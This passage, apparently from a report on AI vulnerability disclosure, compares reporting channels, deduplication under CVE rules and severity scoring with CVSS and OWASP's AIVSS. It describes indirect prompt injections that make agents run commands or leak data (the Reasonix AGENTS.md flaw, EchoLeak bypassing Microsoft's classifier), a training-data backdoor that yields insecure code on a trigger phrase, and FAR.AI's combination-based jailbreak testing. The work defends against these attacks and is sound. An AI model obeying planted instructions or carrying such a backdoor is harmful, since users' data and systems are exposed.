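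MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, is more relevant to security. It includes case studies, and MITRE also accepts incident reports for it. AVID distinguishes its own database from ATLAS by saying that ATLAS covers only deliberate attacks. Defenders can learn from ATLAS how attackers work, but they cannot tell from a technique's name which products are vulnerable to it. The number of real cases also seems modest. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that drew 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined.

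### Papers, blogs and social media

Many findings appear only in a research paper, on a company's blog or on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks would rather publish on X than sign an indefinite non-disclosure agreement. A public post also brings immediate credit, but it reveals the method to attackers and the developer at the same time.

Some of these findings reach a database later, but this depends on somebody noticing the original post and can take a long time. Majumdar mentions that AVID's 2026 release included failures that Wiz, Mindgard and The Browser Company had reported. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report about a language model that judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The finding comes from a tweet of 19 March 2022, and AVID dates its report 17 January 2025. Bias with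 no attacker is perhaps less urgent than a security flaw, but nearly three years is still a long delay for a finding that was already public.

### The survey of 12 reporting systems

The most detailed comparison of these channels is Longpre and colleagues' survey, done before they built FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to many recipients. They chose 12 of the most prominently discussed reporting systems, aiming for a mix of developers, incident databases and security organisations. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they examined the forms and recorded what each one accepts, how many fields it has, and what happens to a report after it is submitted.

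| Reporting system | Accepts | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Sharing or coordination | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 7 (4) | No | Yes | Yes |
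| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 53 (15) | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 13–19 (6) | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 10 (9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 19 (7) | Yes | No | Yes |
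| AIAAIC, an independent incident repository | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 10 (9) | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 29 (7) | No | Yes | Yes |

Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, 9 have a route to publication, and 8 have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Four accept only vulnerabilities and three accept only incidents, so a finder has to classify a flaw before knowing where to send it. The systems that classify flaws or harms use different categories. Only Google's and CERT/CC's forms ask whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. People who receive reports told the team that they need this information to decide what to handle first.

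In the table, a "yes" for sharing or publication means only that the organisation has a process for it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Anthropic's row shows a route to publication because it covers the company's security form, although its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks requires secrecy. The OECD entry is a proposed framework that some governments use internally, and the public cannot submit reports through it. The table omits Microsoft, Meta, SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers.

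Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, six for incident databases, five for AI safety organisations, four for bodies that coordinate vulnerability reports and three for bounty platforms. The other eight came from organisations such as the OECD and RAND. The experts watched demonstrations of early versions of FLARE-AI, answered written questions and discussed the design. Security researchers also used FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had found.

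Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew they could report flaws to CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Some had asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers. Finders wanted short reporting forms and worried that long ones would put people off, but recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

All this is good evidence that the channels are inconsistent and hard to find, but much weaker evidence that the inconsistency does harm. Longpre and colleagues compared forms and collected opinions, and did not count reports that never arrived, arrived late or went to the wrong place. Their view that repeated forms "likely" discourage reporting is a reasonable guess. They mostly asked the experts how to design a better form, and 12 of the 14 academics came from universities where one of the paper's authors works.

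There is also no comparison with ordinary software, where someone who finds the same bug in three companies' programs may well have to fill in three forms too. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software, but a count of fields cannot establish that. They list reporting rates and speed of handling as subjects for future research.

### One finding, three developers

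Suppose a researcher discovers that text hidden in a web page can make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each send a user's private data to a stranger. Because the flaw leaks private data, it should qualify for each developer's security form. She completes 7 fields for OpenAI, 9 to 20 for Anthropic and 10 to 12 for Google, a total of 26 to 39. If she also reports the flaw to CERT/CC and AVID, the total rises to between 62 and 87 fields, 36 or 37 of them required.

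Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reporting forms ask for much of the same information, so a researcher reporting a leak would presumably describe the attack, name the product and explain how to reproduce the leak on each form.

None of the three developers' forms collects more than 12 of the nearly 30 kinds of information the team looked for. Google's form has a place to mention a blog post she has already written about the attack, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not. Most forms also lack separate fields for the model's version and access channel. She may also want to tell each company that the other two have the same problem. Vulnerability coordinators asked the team to include a field for this in FLARE-AI because it would help avoid duplicated work.

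She could avoid most of this work by writing only to CERT/CC and asking its staff to contact all three developers, so 87 fields is a worst case. Part of the problem is that many AI researchers don't know this route exists.

A jailbreak would be harder to report than a data leak. If her prompt made all three models give instructions for a chemical weapon, she would have to apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounty programmes and promise secrecy. At Google, she could use only the feedback buttons.

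Suppose that six months after the researcher reported the data leak, a security officer at a company that uses all three assistants wants to know about attacks of this kind. The reports to the three developers are probably still private. There may be no CVE record, because OpenAI generally assigns no identifiers to flaws on its own servers. CERT/CC will have published an advisory only if it received and accepted the case. AVID will have a report if the researcher filed one or a maintainer imported it, and the AI Incident Database is likely to have an entry only if an actual leak made the news. Otherwise the officer has to find the researcher's blog post by guessing the words she used.

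Reports of Morse code attacks are already scattered across databases. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the Grok trading bot. AVID has a report of a prompt injection called "Morse Code Businessman", which works on several OpenAI models, and separate reports of Garak's Morse code test on Kimi-K2, Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The titles don't show whether the trading bot was attacked in the same way as any of these models, so anyone comparing them would have to read every entry.

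## Different labels for the same flaw and the problem of finding duplicates

Someone who has gathered every report of an attack from AVID, the AI Incident Database and blogs still has to decide which reports describe the same flaw, a task security people call deduplication. Staff who miss a duplicate investigate the same flaw twice. If they mistake two different flaws for one, they may repair the first and close the report on the second without repairing it.

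Ordinary software has rules for deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw, and analysts usually have the evidence to apply them. AI security has several lists of labels, which are useful for other purposes but are a poor substitute for these rules.

### One attack under five schemes

In November 2026 VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, published CVE-2026-123653 for a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent. According to the record, which CIRCL reproduces, the flaw was in the function discoverDocs, which apparently gathers documents for the agent to read. Judging by the title of the finder's write-up, an attacker could plant instructions in AGENTS.md, a file where programmers leave guidance for AI agents, and get the agent to run commands. This is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the hostile text is in material the model reads, not in the user's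 message.

Suppose someone poisons a public dataset by adding doctored examples. A language model trained on it then writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

Security staff could label these two cases under at least five schemes, including MITRE ATLAS, AVID and CWE. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, also publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, and NIST has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

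| Scheme | What its entries mostly name | The Reasonix flaw | The poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's top 10 | Risks to an application | Prompt injection, perhaps also excessive agency | Data and model poisoning, perhaps also supply chain |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoning of training data |
| AVID | Effects, and stages of development | No exact entry; "adversarial example" is probably closest | "Ingest poisoning" |
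| CWE | Weaknesses in a product | CWE-1427 and CWE-349, as VulDB chose | No AI-specific entry as of April 2026 |
| NIST's taxonomy | Attacks, by goal and stage of learning | Indirect prompt injection | Backdoor poisoning |

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy are the easiest to apply here because both classify attacks, and each case description includes the attack. They would be less help to a customer who noticed only that a model sometimes wrote insecure code, because the customer could not tell from the outside whether the cause was poisoning or a lot of bad code in the training data.

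OWASP's categories overlap. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, includes poisoned training data under supply-chain risk, although data and model poisoning is a separate category. The Reasonix flaw is a prompt injection because of how the attack starts. It is arguably also a case of excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more permissions or autonomy than it needs, because that excess is why the attack can do so much damage.

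CWE describes what the makers of a product did wrong, and its entry on prompt injection calls the name an "attack-oriented term". VulDB labeled the Reasonix flaw as both CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, and CWE-349, which covers software that accepts untrusted data along with trusted data. Another analyst might reasonably have chosen CWE-250, running with unnecessary privileges, which CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* also calls "Excessive Agency".

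That page, from April 2026, lists 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products, only four of which are specific to AI. These are prompt injection, poor handling of manipulated inputs in recognition systems, failure to check a generative model's output, and badly chosen settings for running a model. None is data poisoning. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a separate list of AI weaknesses that would include weak filtering of data. CWE acknowledges that it is "still difficult" to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses underneath them. Its October release added a way to record that two entries overlap, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026), although the maintainers expect overlaps to be uncommon.

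AVID's taxonomy has two views, one that sorts problems by effect (security, ethics or performance) and one that sorts them by stage of development (from planning to deployment). The stage can be hard to choose. The AVID report on country bias that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce lists the stage as "deployment", though the bias presumably came from training. A contributor could file the poisoned dataset under data preparation, when the bad examples were added, or under deployment, when they harmed someone.

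OWASP has mapped its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, which helps companies that organise their defences by one framework and report to their auditors by another. But nobody can convert a particular flaw's OWASP label into a CWE label without finding out what the developers did wrong, because techniques, weaknesses and effects don't correspond one to one.

The overlaps probably distort the statistics too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners again ranked prompt injection as the top risk in the August 2026 list despite relatively few recorded incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the list, said in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026) that expert judgement and incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. An agent that obeys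 a planted instruction and deletes a customer's files could count towards either category. Part of the gap between the two risks may therefore come from how people classify incidents, though victims may also fail to notice prompt injections.

Even perfect agreement on labels would do little to help find duplicates. In CIRCL's copy of the CVE records, 29 records cite the weakness type CWE-1427, and each describes a different flaw. A shared label narrows the search, but someone still has to compare the individual reports.

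### How analysts find duplicates in ordinary software

Under the CVE rules on independent fixes and shared code, whether two reports count as duplicates depends on how the flaws would be repaired. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, an integer overflow and a buffer overflow that can happen only after it count as one vulnerability. A CNA that cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign a single identifier, but a CNA that cannot tell whether two products share the vulnerable code should assign separate ones. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier.

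To apply these rules, an analyst with two reports can compare the product and affected versions, then the component or function, then the type of mistake. If all of these match, the analyst can run both demonstrations on the same copy of the software, install the fix for one report, and see whether the other report's demonstration still works. Under the CVE rules, a record should contain enough of this information to distinguish the flaw from similar ones.

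The Reasonix record contains nearly everything needed to recognize a duplicate. It gives the function, the file, the fixed version (2.53.0) and the exact code change. Anyone with a second report could check whether it involved the same function and whether the same change fixed the flaw. The record also links to VulDB's number for the flaw and to a GitHub discussion, so the different labels do no harm.

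Comparing versions alone would be less reliable. The title of the finder's submission mentions Reasonix 1.17.8, but the record's list of affected versions begins at 2.0. Someone who received another report about 1.17.8 might conclude from that list that it described a different flaw. The function name would probably correct the mistake.

Ordinary software still gets duplicate identifiers. An older CVE Program guide, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, gives several causes: nobody researched how two codebases were related, two CNAs assigned numbers without talking to each other, or somebody made a typo. Under the current rules, CNAs should ask whether a requester has already approached another CNA. AI laboratories in a CVE Program pilot for numbering flaws they find in other people's software must also check for duplicates.

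Copied code can lead honest analysts to give one flaw several numbers. Suppose three programs for serving AI models contain the same unsafe routine, copied from a fourth project. Different people report the bug in each program, months apart and to different CNAs. Each CNA sees a flaw in one product and assigns a number. The rules recommend separate numbers while nobody knows whether the products share code, so the assignments become an error only when somebody compares the source. The CNAs can then merge the records. In choosing which number to keep, they should consider which came first and how widely people use each one.

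Until then, the extra identifiers matter little to a customer who needs the patch for one of the servers, but they matter more to users of the fourth project, because nobody has traced the three fixes back to the routine's source.

### The same steps for a model's behaviour

Suppose two people independently report a jailbreak of the same chatbot to its developer. An analyst checking for duplicates starts by comparing the product and version, but reporting forms often don't ask for the exact version. A developer can also change a hosted model or its filters without changing the name users see, so two reports about "the same model" a month apart may concern different systems.

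Someone reporting a jailbreak also cannot locate the flaw in a particular function, because the behaviour comes from the model's parameters as a whole. The developer may be able to tell from its logs which filter failed to block the request, but it never shares this information outside the company.

The type of mistake is no easier to compare. One finder might describe a prompt as role play while another describes a very similar prompt as disguising a harmful request, and both could be right. This is a small example of the difficulty CWE has in separating attacks from weaknesses.

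An analyst might compare the text of the prompts instead of the labels. Identical text is a good sign of a duplicate, but a finder can reword or translate a prompt without changing how it works. A strict comparison will therefore miss many duplicates, while a loose one will merge prompts that only share a topic.

As a last step, a developer can fix one flaw and see if the other goes away. But if retraining or a new filter stops both jailbreaks, that shows only that this fix was broad enough to cover both. The CVE rules refer to flaws that are independently *fixable*, so the analyst would also need to know whether a narrower fix could have stopped one jailbreak and not the other. A programmer can often answer this for ordinary code by reading the lines involved, but a model's developer might have to train several versions to find out, which is hardly worth doing just for a catalogue.

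These difficulties apply mainly to a model's behaviour. A prompt injection in an application can be as easy to compare as any other bug if the application's maker fixes a specific piece of code and publishes the details, as the Reasonix flaw shows.

### How many vulnerabilities are 448 jailbreaks?

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published a test of four leading models. Its staff collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, in areas such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

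FAR.AI reported 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these jailbreaks would probably not be eligible for CVE identifiers, but the designers of a registry that accepted them would have to decide what counts as one entry.

| Unit | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
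| Successful attack | 448 | 249 |
| Known technique | 60-odd at most | 60-odd at most |
| Vulnerable model | 1 | 1 |
| Independent fix | Unknown | Unknown |

The number of successful attacks depends heavily on how hard people look. On Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations worked (6.3%), as did 385 of the 500 expert-guided ones (77%). If FAR.AI had tried 1,000 expert-guided attacks and the success rate had stayed the same, it would have reported 833 jailbreaks, although Grok would have been no less secure. It could have tried many more combinations, since 60 techniques can make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three. The total also depends on the threshold for counting an attack as successful, because one that worked on 70% of requests did not count.

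The figure of 448 is therefore effectively a success rate. It is good evidence that Grok's safeguards were weaker than Claude's under this test, but giving each of the 448 its own identifier would mostly produce near duplicates. NVIDIA's warning that numbering attacks on models would add noise seems right for this way of counting.

Counting by technique gives a shorter and more stable list, but one that is closer to a catalogue of attacks than to a registry of vulnerabilities. Combinations also don't fit it well. If an attack works only when three techniques are combined, the rule about interdependent conditions suggests that it exploits a single vulnerability, which doesn't belong to any one of the three.

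A single record for each model would be simple and would tell customers which products were affected, but nobody could use it to track repairs or to tell whether a jailbreak reported in September was new. The record would have to stay open even if SpaceXAI stopped 400 of the 448 attacks.

The CVE rules favour counting vulnerabilities by fix, which is probably the best unit for repair work. If one new filter stopped 300 attacks, a developer could reasonably treat them all as demonstrations of the same vulnerability. But FAR.AI attributes the success of the two stronger models to several independent layers of protection. Any of several layers might stop the same attack, so how the 448 attacks are grouped depends on which layer the developer adds first. Two developers could receive the same list of attacks, make their fixes in different orders and report different numbers of vulnerabilities.

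Read literally, the current CVE rules give an odd result. Nobody outside SpaceXAI can tell which of Grok's jailbreaks are independently fixable, so uncertainty favours one identifier for all of them. Nobody can tell whether Grok and Gemini share whatever makes them vulnerable, so uncertainty favours separate identifiers for the two models. The 697 jailbreaks thus become two vulnerabilities. A single identifier for both models would require that there be no secure way to provide the functionality, which is hard to argue when two other models withstood every attack in the test. (Withstanding 1,500 attacks does not make them secure against all others.)

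A two-level structure would lose less information. Each family of attacks would have one record, with a test result attached for each model, much as AVID intended when it separated vulnerabilities from reports. Somebody would still have to decide where one family ends and another begins.

FAR.AI gave the companies its full findings before publication and removed operational details from the public version. This was sensible, since the attacks could help people build weapons. But without those details, a researcher who finds a way to jailbreak Grok cannot check whether it is one of the 448 and has to rely on SpaceXAI to tell them.

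### What a failed replay shows

An analyst who can't compare two jailbreaks from their written descriptions will try both, but the results are hard to interpret because a prompt that works once may fail the next time.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 20% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. The table also gives the number of attempts an analyst needs to bring the chance of missing a working attack below 5%.

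| Success rate per attempt | Chance of ten failures in a row | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Ten failed attempts are some evidence that a developer has fixed the flaw, but not proof. Suppose that, before testing, an analyst thought a repair was equally likely to have worked completely or to have done nothing. Ten failures should raise the analyst's confidence in the repair from 50% to about 90% if the attack used to succeed 20% of the time, but only to about 63% if it used to succeed 5% of the time. An attack that rarely succeeds still matters because an attacker can run the prompt thousands of times automatically.

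Chance also makes duplicate reports harder to identify. Suppose two finders submit similar prompts that each succeed 20% of the time. The first prompt could work on a model while the second fails ten times by chance. The analyst might then decide that the prompts exploit different flaws, or that the second report is mistaken.

Partial success is also hard to interpret. If one prompt succeeds twice in ten attempts and another succeeds six times, the difference may be due to chance. When two prompts have the same underlying success rate and succeed eight times between them in 20 attempts, ten each, a gap at least this large appears about one time in six (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small samples). Even if the analyst ran enough tests to show that the rates were equal, the flaws could still be different, because two unrelated jailbreaks can easily both work a fifth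 of the time.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they may not be. A developer might update its filters halfway through the test, or block an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, and either change would affect a whole run of attempts. Reports would be much easier to compare if finders recorded the date, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes. They would also need to say what they were repeating. "Works 75% of the time" might mean that one request succeeded in 75 of 100 attempts or, as in FAR.AI's test, that an attack worked on three quarters of a set of different requests.

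### Matching reports automatically

A program could in principle compare thousands of reports and suggest likely duplicates. To test it, researchers would need pairs of reports that experts had already judged to be duplicates or not, and would have to measure how many duplicates the program missed and how many separate flaws it merged. Merging separate flaws is probably the worse error, since a merged report may never reach anyone who could fix the flaw. One of Krawczyk and colleagues' four research questions is about the similarity between known signs of attack and newly observed AI material.

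At a forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on how well language models classify faulty code. The models were better at telling whether code was vulnerable than at choosing the right CWE entry, and they sometimes chose the wrong entry within the correct family of weaknesses. Okeke acknowledged that the reference labels, which came from the NVD, might also contain errors. A program that merged reports because they had the same automatically assigned label would inherit these mistakes. The study covered ordinary code, for which the categories are much more settled than for jailbreaks.

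At the same forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool for volunteers who maintain open-source software. Among other things, it checks whether the files and functions mentioned in a report exist, because AI-written reports sometimes invent them. This is an easy way to discard bad reports before a person reads them. It would not work for jailbreak reports, which usually mention no files or functions.

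### What the July forum heard about duplicates

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the forum, and hundreds answered live questions about their work. Of those who took part, 49% handled incoming reports and 44% assigned or published CVE identifiers. Many described a large rise in reports, in some cases tenfold or more, which they attributed to AI tools that find bugs. Participants repeatedly mentioned duplicates, along with false alarms and reports of bugs with no effect on security. The CVE Program's summary of the written answers describes triage, including deduplication, as the main bottleneck.

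Ken Williams of Broadcom, a maker of chips and software, gave a more specific example. Organisations may discover a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outside months later, which creates more work. Stig Palmquist, who spoke about the burden on open-source maintainers, said that AI-generated reports were often so long that real findings became harder to assess. (Ten copies of a three-line report are presumably less of a nuisance than ten essays.)

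This is credible evidence that duplicates take up the time of people who are already overloaded. It is less useful for estimating how many duplicates there are, because the notes include no duplicate rate, the participants chose to attend an event about this problem, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run.

Nearly all of the evidence also concerns ordinary software, where duplicates were accumulating even though a registry, CVE, already existed. A public record cannot prevent the kind of duplicate Williams described if the company has not yet published the flaw, because the outside finder has nothing to look up. Matching can be laborious even after publication. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the forum that staff have to check by hand which products contain a known flaw, because product names are inconsistent and identifiers are incomplete.

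A registry helps most once a flaw is public, because a careful finder can then search for it and decide not to report it again. Many jailbreaks never become public, since developers rarely publish the reports they receive, so the tenth person to find one is no more likely than the second to discover the earlier reports. It would be fairly easy to tell from developers' own records whether duplicates are common enough to burden them, for example by counting how many reports each company closes as duplicates.

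## Scoring AI flaws with CVSS and its adaptations

Once a security team knows which reports describe the same flaw, it usually starts from a CVSS score to decide how urgent the flaw is. EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test of how well CVSS works for AI because it has a full CVE record and two different scores.

An attacker could use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to steal a company's data by sending a single email that nobody had to click on. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw.

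### The formula and EchoLeak's two scores

An analyst scoring a flaw with CVSS 3.1 makes eight judgements. Four concern how easy the attack is: where the attacker can launch it from (attack vector), whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required), and whether another person has to take part (user interaction). Three concern damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, is whether a flaw in one component affects resources outside that component's security boundary.

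Each answer has a fixed weight. For the three kinds of damage, "high" counts as 0.56, "low" as 0.22 and "none" as 0. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the rest of the calculation, in which the letters are the initials of the attributes:

- Combined damage, D = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × D
- Impact, if scope is changed = 7.52 × (D − 0.029) − 3.25 × (D − 0.02)¹⁵
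- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If the impact is zero, the score is zero. Otherwise the score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope is changed, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, while the NVD scored it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Both agreed that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user interaction. CVSS weights these answers at 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives an exploitability score of 3.89. Both also rated the impact on confidentiality as high and the impact on availability as none.

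| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Combined damage | 0.657 | 0.560 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 3.60 |
| Impact plus exploitability | 8.60 | 7.48 |
| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

The whole gap therefore comes from two judgements, on scope and integrity. Changing only the scope answer would have raised the NVD's score to 8.6, and changing only the integrity answer would have raised it to 8.2. The record gives no reason for either choice. Microsoft may have thought that the stolen documents belonged to systems other than Copilot, and that the planted instructions slightly corrupted Copilot's behaviour. The NVD could reasonably argue that the flaw only leaked data.

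Microsoft also recorded that an official fix existed and that exploit code was unproven. CVSS's optional adjustments for these two factors lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. Someone copying "the CVSS score" from this record could therefore report any of three numbers in good faith.

Version 4.0 of CVSS drops scope and has analysts rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to "subsequent" systems, which OWASP considers the most significant change for AI agents. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the three values that user interaction can now take (none, passive and active). A new attribute, attack requirements, covers part of what attack complexity used to, and a lookup table that experts ranked by severity replaces the formula. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, defaults to the most severe values for current threats and the customer's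 environment, so analysts who know nothing about either get a worst-case score. EchoLeak's record has no version 4.0 score.

### Where AI flaws strain the attributes

**Attack complexity** has only two values in CVSS version 3.1, low and high, so it can't show that a prompt works one time in five. The closest precedent is probably a race condition, a bug that an attacker can exploit only if two operations happen to occur in the right order. Exploiting one may take many attempts, and analysts tend to count this toward a higher complexity rating.

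By that reasoning, an unreliable prompt injection has high complexity. But an attacker can email it to more people without needing any more skill. If the message works on 5% of assistants and each result is independent, sending it to 100 employees gives a 99.4% chance of at least one success. A low complexity rating therefore seems better for the company, although a high one describes the danger to any single employee.

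**User interaction** records whether an attack needs a person other than the attacker to take part. An attack on an agent that browses the web on a schedule clearly does not. The answer is less clear when an assistant reads a hostile page only because its owner asked for a summary. Stored cross-site scripting, where hostile code on a page runs whenever someone visits, raises a similar question in ordinary web security. CVSS's published examples count the visit as user interaction. But *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found that only 58% of CVSS users counted it when asked to score such a flaw.

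The two attributes strongly affect the score. The table shows what EchoLeak's score would be if analysts changed only their answers for these attributes.

| Alternative judgement | Microsoft's score becomes | NVD's score becomes |
|---|---|---|
| High attack complexity | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| User interaction required | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Both | 6.9 | 5.3 |

As far as the record shows, neither change is right for EchoLeak, but both could be defended for a less reliable attack on an assistant that waits for questions. Such a flaw could score anywhere from 5.3 to 9.3. In the table, changing only the complexity in Microsoft's answers to high gives 7.5, the same score the NVD gave, so two analysts can agree on the number while disagreeing about three of the eight attributes.

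**Scope** becomes unclear when a model calls tools. Suppose a planted instruction makes an assistant fetch a file from a document store and put it in a web request. One analyst could say the damage has spread to the store, a separate system, while another could say the store worked properly because the assistant had permission to read the file. Version 4.0's separate ratings make this disagreement more visible, but analysts still have to decide where one system ends. OWASP advises them to count every system the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. Those systems vary by customer, but FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* specifies one base score that assumes the reasonable worst case across all deployments. If a few customers have connected the agent to their payment systems, the score may reflect that access even for customers who haven't.

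**Impact** is the hardest part of CVSS to apply to jailbreaks. If a jailbreak only produces instructions for making a weapon, the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is "none", and the score is 0.0 however dangerous the instructions are. An analyst could instead argue that the model's output has lost its integrity. Assuming an easy attack over a network, that raises the score to 5.3 if the integrity damage is rated low and 7.5 if it is rated high. None of these scores measures how much the instructions would help someone build a weapon.

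People sometimes choose CVSS values to get the score they want. Wunder and colleagues asked participants to score two minor shortcomings that help an attacker only in combination with a real vulnerability and should normally score zero. Fewer than 10% gave them zero. One participant said they had arbitrarily chosen "physical" as the attack vector to bring the score down to "low". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic and several partners are drafting a separate scale for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS.

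### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS on the premise that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act by itself than in a passive tool. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the current version in mid-2026, according to Spektion, a security vendor.

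An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The sum of the factors determines how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 to add:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if neither is true. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

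OWASP tells assessors not to use CVSS 3.1 scores, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores can be used. Suppose an assessor follows the NVD's reading and records high confidentiality damage to Copilot and no other damage. For an easy attack that needs no user interaction, CVSS 4.0 then gives a score of 8.7. The factor values below are two plausible readings of OWASP's rubric for an assistant like Copilot, not values that OWASP or Microsoft has published.

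| Factor | What it covers | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tools | Breadth and power of tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Control through ordinary language | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Context | Use of surrounding data in decisions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different results from the same input | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing decisions | 0.5 | 1 |
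| Persistence | Memory | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Changing roles or permissions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Work with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.5** | **6.0** |

The finders described their method publicly, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. On the lower reading, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.32 and the AIVSS score is 9.0. On the higher reading, the score is 9.5. Both scores are "critical", so a fairly large disagreement about the factors does not change the label.

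The mitigation factor makes much more difference. Microsoft had defences against this kind of attack, but EchoLeak got past them. The score stays at 9.0 if the assessor calls those defences ineffective, but falls to 7.5 if the assessor calls them partial. That is a bigger change than all ten factors together could produce from this starting point. OWASP describes CVSS as a "baseline risk floor", yet the mitigation factor can take a score well below that baseline. OWASP also says its limit of 0.67 is provisional and needs to be calibrated with data from real deployments.

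A more basic problem is that AIVSS can give a high score to a flaw with little effect. In OWASP's first worked example, a powerful agent has a factor sum of 9. A flaw in that agent with a CVSS score of 0 would get 10 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 8.7, just for being in that agent. OWASP might answer that such a flaw would never be scored, and it does advise people to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. This advice is useful, but it suggests that AIVSS is partly scoring the product, while a registry would need a score for the vulnerability.

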